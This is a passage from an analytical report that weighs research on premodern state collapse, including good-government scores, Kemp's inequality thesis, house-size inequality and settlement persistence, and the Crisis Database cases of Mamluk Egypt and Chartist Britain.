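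The link is weaker for control over the ruler, the part of the score closest to inclusive governance. Revenue type correlates at 0.79 with public goods but only 0.44 with control over the ruler. Tibet, for example, relied mainly on taxes from its own people, yet it got the lowest possible score for control over the ruler. New Kingdom Egypt relied mainly on external revenue and scored as high as Athens on public goods. Some of the correlation with control over the ruler also comes from overlap between the two measures, because one of the six items in the control score is whether the ruler could use resources freely, which is close to the definition of external revenue.

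Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a government that people trust will find it easier to collect taxes. Blanton and Fargher-Navarro (2024), in *Collective action, premodern good government, and the transformation from subaltern to politically* *engaged citizenry*, acknowledge that their method does not trace which came first. (Fargher now publishes as Fargher-Navarro.)

The quality of the data varies too. Smith, who studies the Aztecs, thought the coverage of them was acceptable but disagreed with one coding decision. In a reply to Smith's post, an anonymous specialist said the sources for another region were badly out of date.

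### Similar lifespans, harder falls

The researchers measured how long the main features of each regime's policies stayed largely intact. The average was 166.1 years under good government and 152.4 years under more authoritarian rule, which is not a significant difference. In ancient Mesoamerica, by contrast, more collectively governed cities tended to last longer.

The comparison is too imprecise to show that good government makes no difference to survival. If these durations vary about as much as the published focal periods, good government could shorten a regime's life by up to about 45 years or lengthen it by up to about 70.

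Good government brought benefits while it lasted. States that provided more public goods were more likely to see ordinary people's living standards rise. States with better government also tended to have fewer rebellions, violent factional disputes and succession crises, though there were many exceptions (rank correlation about −0.30, p = 0.039).

The researchers sorted the states into three groups by what happened after they fell. In a major decline, the whole political system broke down and population, farming and trade shrank substantially. In a minor decline, the regime fell but population, farming and trade shrank only a little. In the third group, some cities or regions suffered much more than others. States that suffered a major decline had significantly higher scores for good government than those that suffered a minor one (p = 0.04, n = 19).

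Blanton and his co-workers suggest that well-governed states collapsed more severely because their people had come to depend on one another. Good roads and busy markets connected towns and villages, so farmers could specialise and buy what they no longer made. These connections broke down when the state failed. In the Field Museum's *When good governments go bad* (2020), Feinman contrasts this with the fall of an autocracy, which might bring a new leader or a new capital without changing people's lives much.

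Local self-help may also have declined under good government. Blanton and Fargher-Navarro suggest that city neighbourhoods became less important for cooperation once the state dealt with fires and crime. According to Blanton, Feinman and colleagues (2024) in *Political Collapse*, neighbourhoods and villages under autocrats had to organise such things themselves, so they coped better when the government disappeared. But they couldn't easily work together against a fire that spread across a city, or against rich traders who manipulated prices.

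This mechanism is plausible and resembles the Hohokam's dependence on their canals. But the researchers only suggest it. They don't test whether states with more trade or fewer local groups collapsed more severely than others with the same score for good government.

### Ming China

The Ming dynasty, which ruled China from 1368 to 1644, is one of four cases in which the researchers trace the fall to leaders who failed to meet their obligations to the people they ruled. It scored 51, among the highest totals in the sample. Its founder, the Hung-wu emperor, came from a peasant family and wanted government to serve the general good. The state funded thousands of schools to prepare poorer students for the civil service examinations. It surveyed land to make taxes fairer, and village granaries protected families from shortages and from merchants who overcharged. A separate branch of government,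 the Censorate, watched officials and collected complaints about them. The emperors were supposed to live frugally and were forbidden to profit from trade.

Later emperors lost interest in these duties. The Chia-ching emperor (reigned 1522–1566) became absorbed in Taoist ceremonies and alchemy. The Wan-li emperor, who ruled later, sought to enrich himself by sending palace eunuchs, who worked outside the normal administration, to extract wealth illegally. He stayed in his palace and avoided the officials who objected.

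Blanton and his colleagues argue that this neglect weakened the state in stages. People lost confidence in the emperor, and without proper supervision officials took bribes and collected too much tax. Revenue fell, so the state spent less on flood control and fighting crime. Farming suffered, more people became destitute, and rebellions broke out. The state also neglected its northern defences, and the Manchus invaded and replaced the dynasty in 1644.

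The theory explains why such a decline might reinforce itself. A farmer who sees the dyke crumbling has less reason to pay next year's tax. If he stops paying, there is even less money for the dyke, and his neighbours begin to wonder why they still pay. An autocrat who relied on a silver mine rather than taxes could be just as idle or greedy without losing much income.

The timing fits the theory less well. The researchers themselves say that emperors were already neglecting their duties more often not long after 1400, so the dynasty survived about two centuries of frequently poor leadership, including much of the period in which it received its high score. The Censorate and the rest of the administration may have worked well without an attentive emperor, in which case the emperors mattered less than the theory suggests.

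The Ming also fell during the coldest century of the Little Ice Age, and northern China suffered a severe drought in the dynasty's last years. Farmers whose crops failed couldn't pay their taxes, whatever they thought of the emperor. The written record may exaggerate the emperors' role too, because Chinese court historians traditionally blamed a dynasty's fall on its rulers' failings, and the official history of the Ming was written under the Manchus. Local tax records could help separate these explanations. If the emperors' conduct was the main cause, payments should have fallen even in districts with good harvests.

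### Venice, Rome and Mughal India

| State | Score | Period scored | Alleged breach | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venice | 51.5 | 1290–1600 | Council spared a doge's family in the 1620s | Surrender to Napoleon in 1797 |
| Ming China | 51 | 15th century | Emperors neglected government and sought wealth | Manchu conquest in 1644 |
| Roman High Empire | 48 | 69–192 | Commodus neglected government after 180 | Over a century of crisis |
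| Mughal India | 45 | 1556–1658 | Aurangzeb ended religious neutrality from the 1650s | Too weak by about 1750 to resist the East India Company |

Mughal India fits the argument best. The emperor Akbar had promised religious neutrality and appointed Hindus as well as Muslims to office. His great-grandson Aurangzeb taxed Hindus more heavily than Muslims and approved the destruction of new temples. This broke the bargain with a very large group of taxpayers, and revolts soon followed.

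The Roman and Venetian cases are weaker. Commodus preferred fighting as a gladiator to governing, but when he came to power the empire was already short of money and soldiers and faced a rebellion. In Venice, a council failed to punish the doge, the republic's elected head, after his sons went into forbidden businesses and one of them became a bishop. The republic lasted about 170 years after that. It had also lost much of its economy as trade shifted to the Atlantic, and it suffered a series of epidemics from the 1630s.

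Blanton and colleagues write in their 2024 article that they could not find an external cause, such as drought, epidemic or conquest by a stronger enemy, for any of the four collapses. This is hard to accept for Venice, given their own earlier account, and doubtful for the Ming, given the drought.

The researchers also chose these four cases because they thought the leaders were mainly to blame. Any state that lasts for centuries will have some bad rulers, and many states survive them. To show that bad rulers bring down well-governed states, the researchers would need to compare how often such states fell after bad rulers and after good ones.

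### Small groups and further to fall

The wider finding that well-governed states fell harder is based on 19 states. Expressed as a correlation, the link between good government and a major decline would be about 0.47, which is almost the same as Peregrine's correlation for the cold of 536 and just as imprecise. The small sample is therefore as much a reason to discount this finding as it is to discount Peregrine's.

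Another reason for caution is that the project was not designed to study collapse. The researchers took up the question later because they were worried about the decline of modern democracies. They had also coded 39 variables, which leaves even more room for chance findings than Peregrine's six outcomes did.

Well-governed states also tended to have more people, so they had more people to lose. The correlation between public goods and population is 0.46 in the 2020 article and 0.69 in the 2024 review. A village that had grown to 200 people in a well-governed state and shrank to 90 after its government fell would have lost 55% of its population. A village that had stayed at 100 under an autocrat and shrank to 90 after its government fell would have lost 10%. The first decline would look major and the second minor, although both villages end up the same size. The researchers report no test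 of the severity of decline that accounts for earlier population or wealth.

Foreign conquest complicates the comparison too. Nine of the 14 states funded mainly by external revenue have focal periods that end between 1870 and 1900, when European empires were taking over much of Africa and Southeast Asia. Only five of the other 16 do. A colonial power that deposed a sultan might leave most villages and fields as they were, which would look like a minor decline. By contrast, the Aztec and Inca empires, which had above-average scores, fell to Spanish invaders who brought smallpox. If the coders counted these as major declines, they were partly measuring the effects of a new disease.

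### Scored in good times

The interpretation of the finding depends most on the choice of focal periods. The coders scored Ming China on the fifteenth century, but the dynasty fell in 1644. The period they scored for Venice ended almost two centuries before the republic did. Both states would probably have scored lower in their last decades, and their falls would then have been less clear evidence against good government.

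So the finding is about states that had once been well governed. The researchers' explanation depends on this, since they argue that leaders abandoned good government first and that collapse followed. If they are right, losing good government is dangerous for people who have come to rely on it, which is a reason to protect it, for example with a reliable way to remove bad leaders. The finding gives no reason to prefer autocracy, under which people never had many of those benefits.

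### Failure from within

Unlike Peregrine, who started from a shock, Blanton and his colleagues started from states that eventually fell, for many reasons, and compared how bad the aftermath was. Because every state in their sample fell, their results can't show how likely a well-governed state was to survive a drought or a volcanic winter. The four cases they examine closely concern slow failures by leaders, so the study is better evidence about internal decay than about climate shocks.

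Both findings could be true. Public granaries might carry a population through three bad harvests, but losing the granaries might leave people worse off than neighbours who had always stored their own grain. If good government prevents small crises from becoming serious, only very large ones will bring it down, and those would do great damage under any government.

A climate shock could also start the kind of failure the researchers describe. If the rains failed and villagers found their granary empty because officials had sold the grain, they would learn within one season that their taxes had bought them nothing. Many might then stop paying just when the state most needed money for relief.

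## House sizes, inequality and how long settlements lasted

Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at the University of Cambridge, also thinks that states mostly fail from within, but he blames inequality rather than leaders who break a bargain with taxpayers. His book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) argues that inequality weakens a society until it collapses under a drought or an invasion it might once have survived. The largest comparison of inequality with how long people stayed in one place seems to be evidence against this. Over the past 10,000 years, settlements with more unequal house sizes lasted slightly longer.

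### Kemp's case against inequality

Kemp calls large unequal societies Goliaths, because they are violent and more fragile than they look. In an interview with the podcast The Great Simplification (2025), he defines a Goliath as a collection of dominance hierarchies, which are rankings enforced by violence, such as master over slave. He thinks Goliaths emerge where people depend on food that is easy to see, steal and store, where a small group can control the best weapons, and where ordinary people have nowhere else to go. Farmers in Papua New Guinea grew bananas, yams and taro for thousands of years without forming a state. Kemp says this is because these crops spoil too quickly for a ruler to hoard.

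Once such a hierarchy exists, it tends to become steeper. Land and other capital usually gain value faster than wages, and the rich can use their wealth to hire soldiers, win followers and spread stories that justify their position. Wismayer writes in *Humanity's Endgame*, a profile of Kemp, that elites eventually become so concerned with keeping power that they can't deal with a rebellion or a natural disaster. Penguin, the publisher of Kemp's book, says inequality "hollowed these Goliaths out" before an external shock finished them off.

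Kemp's main example is Çatalhöyük, the Neolithic town in Turkey. For about 1,000 years its people lived in houses of similar size, and men and women ate the same food and did the same work. House sizes then began to diverge, and the Gini coefficient doubled within three centuries. A few centuries later the town was empty. Kemp sees similar patterns at Cahokia in North America, Tiwanaku in the Andes and Jenne-Jeno in Mali. He argues that in almost every case, signs of inequality such as larger monuments, richer graves and big pots for feasts became more common before the end.

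The evidence from Çatalhöyük is less clear than this suggests. *But some were more equal than others* compared storage rooms, grinding tools, burials, wall paintings and imported shells in 20 of the town's buildings. Many of these were distributed most unequally in the middle of the town's history, when its population was also largest, and more equally later. Differences in grinding equipment fell especially sharply. If this is right, the town was becoming economically more equal before people left it. But the evidence for the late period comes from only three houses, built one on top of another, which may not be typical of the town.

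Kemp could reply that inequality had already done its damage by the time it peaked. That is possible, but if a collapse can come centuries after inequality peaks, almost any settlement that was ever unequal will fit the theory. The other examples are all places that failed, so they can't show how many places became more unequal and then lasted another 500 years.

### Lifespans and limits

Kemp's broader evidence is a list he compiled of 300 states from the past 5,000 years. Their risk of ending rises for about the first 200 years and then stays high. This doesn't show that growing inequality is the cause, because debts, salt in the soil or Tainter's costly layers of officials could also build up as states age, and would explain the pattern just as well.

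The Fairness Foundation's *Cursed by inequality* (2025), a summary of a talk by Kemp, cites a review of 28 premodern states in which inequality averaged 77% of its theoretical maximum. The maximum depends on how rich a society is, because the elite must leave its workers enough to live on. If average income is twice what a person needs to survive, and a tiny elite takes everything above that minimum, the Gini coefficient for income is about 0.5. At 77% of that maximum, most people would still have little to spare, even though the Gini would be only about 0.39.

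This is good evidence that premodern elites took a great deal, and families with no reserves must have been very vulnerable to a failed harvest. But it doesn't show that inequality made states collapse. If nearly all states were close to the maximum, inequality can't explain why one lasted 80 years and another 400. Kemp also says that more egalitarian societies often survived environmental shocks. This agrees with Peregrine's results, though Peregrine measured how widely leaders shared power, not how equal wealth was.

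Some reviewers have remarked on how much the theory tries to explain. Andrew Lynch of The Irish Times placed *Goliath's Curse* in the "great unifying theory" genre, according to an encyclopedia entry on the book. Peace Magazine's *Goliath’s Curse* (2026) calls it a "grand narrative" and says Kemp knows that 99.99% of the people who lived in these millennia are missing from the historical record. Their absence matters a great deal because Kemp's argument is largely about how the poor lived and why they stopped supporting their rulers.

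### Comparing settlements with their neighbours

In *Housing inequality and settlement persistence are associated across the archaeological record*, Lawrence, Bogaard and colleagues (2025) studied settlements in general rather than famous collapses. They calculated a Gini coefficient for house size at each site and compared it with persistence, or how long the settlement was occupied. They took persistence as a sign that a community could adapt.

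Regional specialists measured persistence by estimating when substantial, permanent occupation of a settlement began and ended. If people left a village and others resettled it a century later, the researchers counted only the occupation that the measured houses belonged to. A town that shrank to half its size but was never abandoned counted as continuously occupied.

Popular Archaeology's *Archaeologists discover historical link between inequality and sustainability* reports a dataset of more than 47,500 homes at over 2,990 sites. But the researchers could use only sites with good evidence of how long people had lived there, and the statistics of their main model imply about 860 cases. Around 70% of these came from North America and Mesoamerica, fewer than 40 from Europe, and none from Africa, so the results of this global study depend heavily on the Americas.

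Settlements also differed in how long they lasted, averaging 14 years in the Western European sample and 2,177 years on the American Great Plains. Much of this gap probably comes from dating methods. Tree rings can show that a village lasted exactly 14 years, but the stone tools used to date hut circles on the Plains changed so slowly that archaeologists can easily miss long periods when nobody lived there.

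The researchers therefore divided each settlement's lifespan by the average for its region. A village that lasted 30 years where the average was 20 would score 1.5, as would a town that lasted 600 years where the average was 400. They compared inequality with the logarithm of this score so that a few extremely long-lived places wouldn't dominate the results.

This correction is sensible, but it can't remove differences within a region, where archaeologists usually dig more at some sites than at others. The more they dig, the more likely they are to find a settlement's earliest and latest layers, which lengthen its known lifespan. They are also more likely to find the rare, very large house that raises the Gini. Some of the link between inequality and persistence could therefore come from the amount of excavation.

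### A weak link

In the main model, more unequal settlements tended to last slightly longer than others of similar size and rank (slope for inequality = 0.07, P = 0.06). The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from just below zero to about 0.14, so the true link could be twice as strong or nonexistent. When the researchers analysed five large regions separately, the link was not significant in any of them, and in South America it was slightly negative.

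The whole model accounted for about half of the variation in persistence, but inequality contributed very little to this. By far the strongest predictor was how long after the beginning of farming a settlement existed (slope −1.04). Later settlements seemed to have shorter lives. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because pottery and other objects changed faster in later periods, which lets archaeologists date sites more precisely and notice when people had left. If so, the model's fit partly reflects how precisely archaeologists can date sites.

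### Villages, towns and the grain between them

The link also depended on the kind of settlement. The researchers counted the levels of settlement size in each system. A system of villages, towns and one city has three levels, with the villages at level one. Where all the settlements were of one size, and among the smallest settlements in general, those with more unequal houses tended to last less time. At higher levels, settlements with more unequal houses tended to last longer, and a given rise in inequality went with a larger increase in duration in systems with more levels. This trend is less certain for systems with five or six levels, because all the five-level examples come from the Classic Maya and all the six-level ones from Roman Britain.

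Lawrence and his colleagues give two reasons for the positive link in larger places. A large town has many kinds of workers, whose incomes differ, and this variety makes it more likely that somebody will know what to do in a crisis. A large town can also draw food and wealth from the countryside through taxes, rents and trade.

A hypothetical city takes a tenth of the grain from 50 villages. In a bad year it still collects its tenth, so its residents eat while some villages run short of food and break up. The families who control the grain build large houses. After 600 years the city still exists and is very unequal, while the average village has lasted 150 years and has houses of similar size. Inequality and persistence are correlated in this example, but the city lasted because it could take grain from elsewhere, not because it had large houses.

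A village has no other settlements to take grain from, so a family with a much larger house may have gained it at the expense of its neighbours, who can leave if they have somewhere to go. This could explain the negative link between inequality and persistence among small settlements, and it fits Kemp's account of people walking away from would-be rulers. But the study didn't test this explanation, and the smallest settlements may differ in other ways that affect both inequality and persistence.

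If position and size drive both inequality and persistence, governments could reduce inequality without shortening a settlement's life. In the imaginary city, the council could divide the grain more evenly and the city would be just as well fed. Lawrence and his co-workers make this point and name Athens, Teotihuacan, Monte Albán in southern Mexico and Mohenjo-daro in the Indus valley as large, long-lived places with low inequality. These four exceptions show that low inequality was possible in a city, but not that it was easy to achieve.

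The city's success in this example may not have helped the nearby villages. The researchers couldn't test whether large centres lasted longer at the expense of the settlements around them or whether the whole system benefited. To do that, they would need to know how long every settlement in a system lasted. Such records exist for many regions, but nobody has added them to this database.

### One moment in a long life

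The researchers measured inequality at one moment but persistence over the whole life of a settlement, a mismatch they call the snapshot problem. Suppose a town lasts 400 years, with a Gini of 0.15 for the first 300 and 0.40 for the last 100. The town enters the data as long-lived and equal if archaeologists uncover houses from the early period, or as long-lived and unequal if they uncover later ones. Neither record would show the rise in inequality before the end that Kemp's theory predicts.

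Measuring houses from several periods at each site would solve this, but only 23 sites in the dataset had more than one phase, and many of these were unusual. At Aşıklı Höyük in Turkey, people rebuilt their houses in exactly the same arrangement each time, so inequality could hardly change. Nine of the others were in Britain and spanned several phases of the Roman period or the end of Roman rule, when society changed too much for these sites to be a good guide to what normally happens.

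The researchers instead divided each settlement's life into the time before and after the date of the measured houses. Settlements with a longer past did not have higher Ginis, as they should have if settlements simply became more unequal with age. Nor did more unequal settlements last longer after that date, which would be expected if inequality kept settlements going. The researchers conclude that neither inequality nor persistence is likely to cause the other.

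The second comparison is also the closest the study comes to testing Kemp's theory, which implies that a very unequal settlement should have less time left. More unequal settlements did tend to have less time left, but the tendency was too slight to mean much. This is evidence against a strong and general effect, but the dates are so rough that the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

These results also make the main finding look fragile. The years before and after the snapshot add up to the settlement's total lifespan. Neither part was longer in more unequal settlements, so it is odd that the total was. The regional averages and logarithms may explain the difference, but then the positive link depends on how the researchers processed the data.

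### Collectively governed cities in Mesoamerica

Earlier research on Mesoamerica looked at governance instead of house size. According to Lawrence and his colleagues, Gary Feinman, David Carballo and others found that cities there lasted longer if they had more collective government and more urban infrastructure. Collective government is close to what this report means by inclusive governance, so this is one of the few findings that directly connect inclusive governance to how long a place survived.

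This is compatible with the house-size study. Before the researchers controlled for other factors, Mesoamerica was the only large region where more unequal settlements did not last longer, although the slope there was almost flat. Teotihuacan and Monte Albán, two of the four exceptions, are also in Mesoamerica. A city where many people have a say might spend more of its wealth on drains, roads and plazas that make it worth staying in, and less on palaces.

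Cause and effect could run the other way, because a city that lasts 800 years has more time to build infrastructure than one that lasts 200. The governance and infrastructure scores also rely on some of the same physical remains, so they may not be independent evidence. The finding may not apply to other regions either. *Five thousand years of inequality in the Carpathian Basin* used large ditches dug around settlements as a sign of cooperation. Communities there dug far more in the Late Bronze Age than in the Neolithic, yet the largest sites were among the shortest-lived.

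### When a short life is not a failure

In the Carpathian Basin, a large plain in central Europe, the average life of a settlement fell from 398 years in the earlier part of the record to 214 in the later part, while inequality in house size hardly changed. The study suggests that people may have kept inequality low by moving away when some households became too powerful. Land was plentiful, so they could realistically leave. The settlements may have been short-lived because people were free to go. If so, how long a settlement lasted is a poor measure of how well its people lived.

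Lawrence and colleagues point out that a city which lasted for centuries on slave labour is not a model to follow. Persistence also doesn't show how a community handled shocks, because the study didn't record any. A town that lasted 300 years through five droughts would get the same score as one that lasted 300 years with good rain.

Kemp goes further and argues that the end of a state often helped ordinary people. According to Wismayer, people in the lands Rome ruled were 8 centimetres shorter by the end of the Western Empire than earlier trends would have predicted, and grew taller again after it fell. Heavy taxation could explain this, but so could the diseases that spread in crowded towns and along trade routes. Kemp concedes that some collapses were not liberating, and that people in Britain experienced Rome's fall very differently from people elsewhere in Europe.

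### The death of a state and the death of a town

Kemp and Lawrence mostly measure different things, which is why they seem to disagree about whether inequality shortens a society's life. Lawrence measures how long settlements stay occupied, while Kemp measures how long states last, and a settlement can outlast many states. Suppose a town stays occupied for 800 years under four dynasties, and each dynasty falls after 200 years because its nobles have grown too rich and the peasants have stopped obeying. Lawrence would be right to count one unequal settlement with a very long life, and Kemp would be right to count four states that inequality had destroyed.

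Size may also affect states and settlements in opposite ways. The Kirkus review of Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* quotes his figures for the average lifespan of a state, which are 326 years overall and 155 for the largest states. But in the house-size data, larger settlements in larger systems tended to last longer. This may be because a city at the centre of an empire can draw on many provinces for food, while the empire has to hold those provinces together.

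The two arguments overlap where Kemp uses individual towns as evidence. He counts Çatalhöyük and Cahokia as collapses because people left them, and persistence measures how long people stayed in a settlement. The larger dataset gives his argument little support on this point, since unequal settlements were not generally shorter-lived, except among the smallest. His claim that rising inequality brings down states could still be true. Testing it fairly would require tracking inequality over time in many states, including those that became very unequal and survived. Neither Kemp's examples nor the house-size data are enough for this.

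## Crises that ended in breakdown and crises that ended in reform

Kemp's examples are mostly places that failed. Testing an argument like his also requires crises that ended mildly, and the Crisis Database includes both kinds. In *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way*, Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2025) used it to compare 168 crises from prehistory to the industrial age. They found that the consequences of a crisis were largely unpredictable and concluded that there is no typical crisis.

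Several of the same researchers nevertheless recommend three policies to modern governments, based mainly on four past crises that ended in reform. In two of these crises, those of industrial Britain and the United States, the strain came partly from new technology rather than the weather.

### Counting the consequences

In the database, a crisis is a period when unrest, failing institutions or political instability seem to be increasing compared with roughly the previous 50 years. A crisis may start with a shock but doesn't have to. According to *What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?* (FJehn, 2024), a summary of an earlier version of the study, the researchers asked historians for suggestions, searched the literature, found about 250 candidate cases and dropped those with too little evidence.

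Coders then recorded which of 15 possible consequences each crisis had, such as a civil war, an epidemic or the killing of a ruler, and the total is its severity score. France in the late sixteenth century scores high because it had civil wars, massacres, famine, disease and the assassination of a king, and over 3 million people died. The method is simple and treats every case alike, but the murder of one king counts as much as an epidemic. The coders separately recorded reforms that improved people's welfare or freedom, such as wider voting rights.

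About half of the crises led to some kind of civil war, and only about 5% (roughly eight cases) led to collapse. The median crisis lasted 22 years, but some were over within a year and others lasted more than 200. The consequences were uncorrelated with one another, so knowing that a crisis brought an epidemic doesn't help predict whether it also brought a civil war. Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2024) report in the abstract of the earlier version that the size of a state's territory, its religion, the size of its administration and the date of the crisis were little help in predicting the consequences.

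Most crises did not lead to reform, and severe crises were no more likely to do so than mild ones. FJehn reports that reform followed 65% of the crises that included a revolution (an attempt to overthrow the government through mass mobilisation), but only 23% of the others.

### What is left of a simple rule

With 168 cases, even a correlation of about 0.15 would be statistically significant, so the researchers would probably have noticed if large empires generally suffered much worse crises than small kingdoms. The database is less informative about collapse, because eight cases are too few to show a pattern.

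None of the traits in that list measures how widely leaders shared power or how equal wealth was, so the result doesn't contradict Peregrine's finding about inclusive governance. But it does make any single rule about which societies survive less plausible. If epidemics, civil wars and assassinations don't tend to occur together, a trait that protects a society from one may not protect it from the others, and "resilience" may be several unrelated strengths.

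Some of the unpredictability probably comes from gaps in the evidence. Seshat, the databank that includes the Crisis Database, has an entry on a crisis at Cahokia between 1200 and 1250. The people of Cahokia left no written history, so nobody can know whether a rival murdered one of their rulers.

### How pressure builds up

The researchers are more confident about why crises begin. They rely on structural-demographic theory, which the sociologist Jack Goldstone developed in the 1980s and Peter Turchin, one of the founders of Seshat, later extended. The theory divides a society into ordinary people, elites and the state, and describes how growth can bring them into conflict.

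The process starts in a fairly prosperous society with a growing population. Eventually little new land is left to farm, while the number of workers keeps rising. Wages fall, rents rise and most people become poorer. Landowners and employers benefit from the cheap labour, so the rich become richer and more numerous.

The next problem is that too many people compete for elite positions. If a kingdom has 100 senior government posts and 120 qualified candidates, 20 of them will be disappointed. If the number of candidates doubles to 240 a generation later and there are still only 100 posts, 140 will be disappointed, seven times as many as before. Some of these people have money, education and followers, and a strong reason to attack the government.

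Meanwhile the state weakens. Wealthy families use their influence to keep taxes on themselves low, so the government can't easily pay soldiers or help the poor, and people stop trusting it. By this stage an assassination, a riot or a failed harvest could start a major crisis. Goldstone argues that misery among the poor rarely causes a revolution unless part of the elite also turns against the state.

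Researchers combine measures of the three pressures into a Political Stress Indicator. They may measure poverty by wages in one country and by access to farmland in another, which is sensible but gives them some freedom to choose measures that fit the theory. The theory predicts only that a crisis is likely, not how bad it will be. Hoyer and his co-workers compare the similar pressures to the narrow stem of a ginkgo leaf and the many outcomes to its broad fan.

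Turchin has also argued that these pressures rise and fall in long cycles. FJehn thinks the database is evidence against this, because if they did, states would usually end in a major crisis, and many did not.

### Similar weather, different results

The theory offers a reason why similar climate shocks had such different effects. Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating polycrisis*, argue that drought or cold does most damage where these pressures are already high. ("Polycrisis" is a recent word for several crises that make one another worse.)

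China under the Qing dynasty (1644–1911) is their best example, because it faced comparable disasters early and late. In the first half of the period, state granaries helped people through floods and droughts without major unrest. By the nineteenth century, the population had outgrown the available farmland, corrupt officials had let the granaries decline, and many ambitious men had failed to win government posts through the examinations. One of them, Hong Xiuquan, led the Taiping rebellion of 1850–1864, one of the bloodiest civil wars in history. Comparing two periods of the same state removes many of the differences that complicate comparisons between countries, but the later Qing also faced Britain and other foreign powers.

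The Ottoman Empire is a more awkward example. In the 1590s it had its worst drought in six centuries, along with famine, disease, rebellions and foreign wars. Parts of the empire lost half or more of their people between the 1580s and the 1630s, but the state survived. Hoyer and colleagues credit its water supply and its systems for distributing relief, and say that the state remained strong and cohesive. They infer this strength from its defeat of the rebels, but defeating them was part of surviving, so the explanation is nearly circular. They also suggest that the deaths relieved pressure on resources.

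Monte Albán's population fell during the dry ninth century. Many people apparently moved to other settlements in the same valley, including some in its driest parts, so drought alone is a poor explanation. Elite houses grew larger from about 800, and the researchers think people left partly to escape growing inequality. The houses could also have grown because people were leaving, if the families who stayed took over empty plots.

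The researchers chose these three cases to illustrate their argument and say they still need to measure how strong the effect is. Comparing England and France does at least show that climate was not decisive. Both countries had cold weather and political turmoil in the 1640s and 1650s, but between 1789 and 1870, when the climate had improved, France had several revolutions and England had none.

### Egypt after the Black Death

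When plague reached Egypt in 1347, the ruling Mamluks, a military caste, made the disaster worse. *Plague Depopulation and Irrigation Decay in Medieval Egypt* (Borsch 2014) traces the subsequent decay of the irrigation system on which nearly all farming depended.

When the Nile flooded each year, farmers led the water into huge basins and held it behind dikes for 40 to 50 days, until the soil was wet enough for the winter crop. Every spring they had to repair the dikes and clear the canals. Medieval sources put the workforce at about 120,000, and nineteenth-century records give similar numbers. The plague killed so many people that the villages could no longer supply this labour, and the disease returned some 28 times before 1517.

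The Mamluk landholders responded by raising rents and forcing peasants to work without pay. They also kept taxes meant for irrigation. By the early fifteenth century, silt blocked many canals and water leaked through the dikes. Even floods that would once have been dangerously high left fields dry, while elsewhere water poured through broken dikes and flooded whole villages. Borsch estimates that farm output fell by half between 1315 and 1400, and that in 1517 it was still only 42% of its earlier level.

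England also lost a large part of its population to the plague, but wages rose there and many workers became better off. FJehn, following the earlier version of the database study, attributes the contrast with Egypt to how the two countries' elites behaved. But England's elite also tried to hold wages down. Parliament passed laws to do so, which largely failed because employers were so short of workers. Geography also mattered because English fields were watered by rain, while Egyptian fields depended on dikes that many villages maintained together. The same shortage of workers damaged sea defences in coastal Flanders. Borsch treats the loss of labour as the main cause of Egypt's decline and says the elite's conduct greatly intensified it.

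The Mamluks ruled Egypt until 1517, 170 years after the plague arrived, so they did rather well if the test is whether the state survived. Hoyer, Francois and colleagues (2026) nevertheless use Egypt as a warning to modern leaders in their policy brief *Flattening the curve on societal crisis*. They write that the Mamluks spent money and labour on monuments to themselves instead of on relief, and that civil war, the murder of the sultan and, "not long after", the collapse of the state followed.

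So Egypt shows that rulers can do great harm to a country and still keep power. It is harder to tell how much worse ordinary people's lives became, because there were fewer people to feed from the smaller harvest. Borsch's figure for 1400 also comes from treasury records, which could exaggerate the decline if landholders were passing on less of what they collected.

### Chartist Britain

In early nineteenth-century England, new factories drew workers into crowded, unhealthy cities, where many worked long hours for low pay in dangerous conditions. *Crises Averted* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a crisis that could have led to revolution. It dates the crisis from 1819, when troops in Manchester attacked a crowd demanding the vote in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre, to 1838, when reformers published the People's Charter. The Charter's supporters, known as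 Chartists, wanted all men to have the vote.

The dates are debatable. The crisis didn't end when the Charter appeared, since strikes spread across the country in 1842 and riots broke out in 1848. In their 2023 study, several of the same researchers dated the Chartist period from 1838 to 1857.

The evidence of hardship is mixed. Labourers' wages, measured in grams of silver, had been falling since 1750 but rose during the crisis. Hoyer and colleagues credit the reforms for most of this rise, but the first major reforms they describe came in 1832 and 1834, too late to explain any increase in the 1820s. Silver wages also don't measure how much bread a labourer could buy. Average height, which reflects childhood food and disease, declined over the century, despite small gains in its early decades. The decline is better evidence that industrial growth did not make most people healthier.

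The number of new university students rose steeply after 1750, which the researchers read as a sign that too many people were seeking elite careers. The rise could equally mean that a growing economy needed more educated people. Without a count of the available posts, student numbers don't show how many graduates failed to get one.

*Crises Averted* describes the British state as well funded and its financial problems as fairly minor, but the 2026 policy brief says that debt was "skyrocketing" and that a stronger tax system later stabilised it. The disagreement matters because one of the brief's three lessons is that governments should increase their power to raise money. If the state was already strong, its strength may have made reform possible, but the case doesn't show a weak state rescuing itself.

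Parliament extended the vote in 1832 to smaller landowners and some townspeople, and in 1867 to many working men in the towns. It also passed laws to protect factory workers and abolished slavery in most of the empire. The researchers present the Poor Law of 1834 as an attempt to give the poor more support, but it is better known for cutting the cost of relief by sending people to workhouses, and they acknowledge that it set off new riots.

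Reform was also slow. A factory worker who was 30 at the time of Peterloo would have been 78 when the 1867 law passed, and most workers of that age would have died by then. Many farm labourers still had no vote after 1867, and women could not vote on equal terms with men until 1928. People in the colonies gained much less, and British settlement was catastrophic for the indigenous peoples of Australia and Canada.

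That settlement may have helped keep the peace in Britain. Millions of people emigrated, including ambitious ones who could find no good position at home, and from the 1820s the government made leaving easier. Emigration and empire probably meant that the people who had to agree to reform had less to lose by it. But they can't be the whole explanation, because Ireland had more emigration for its size and also more political violence, and France and Spain had empires and still had revolutions.

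### Progressive Era America

The United States went through something similar a few decades later. Railways and factories made the country much richer, but many people worked long hours in dangerous jobs with almost no legal protection. Strikes and riots were common from the 1870s to the 1890s. In Colorado, striking coal miners fought state troops in 1913 and 1914.

After inflation, unskilled workers' wages rose over the long run, apart from a decline at the end of the nineteenth century. Hoyer and his co-workers therefore use relative wages, which divide a worker's pay by the country's output per person. If output per person rises from $100 to $200 while pay rises from $50 to $75, the worker is 50% better off, but the relative wage drops from 0.50 to 0.375. Relative wages show whether pay keeps up with output per person, not whether workers are getting poorer. A sharp fall in average height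 in the late nineteenth century is more direct evidence of harm. At the same time, the number of millionaires rose and the two parties in Congress moved further apart.

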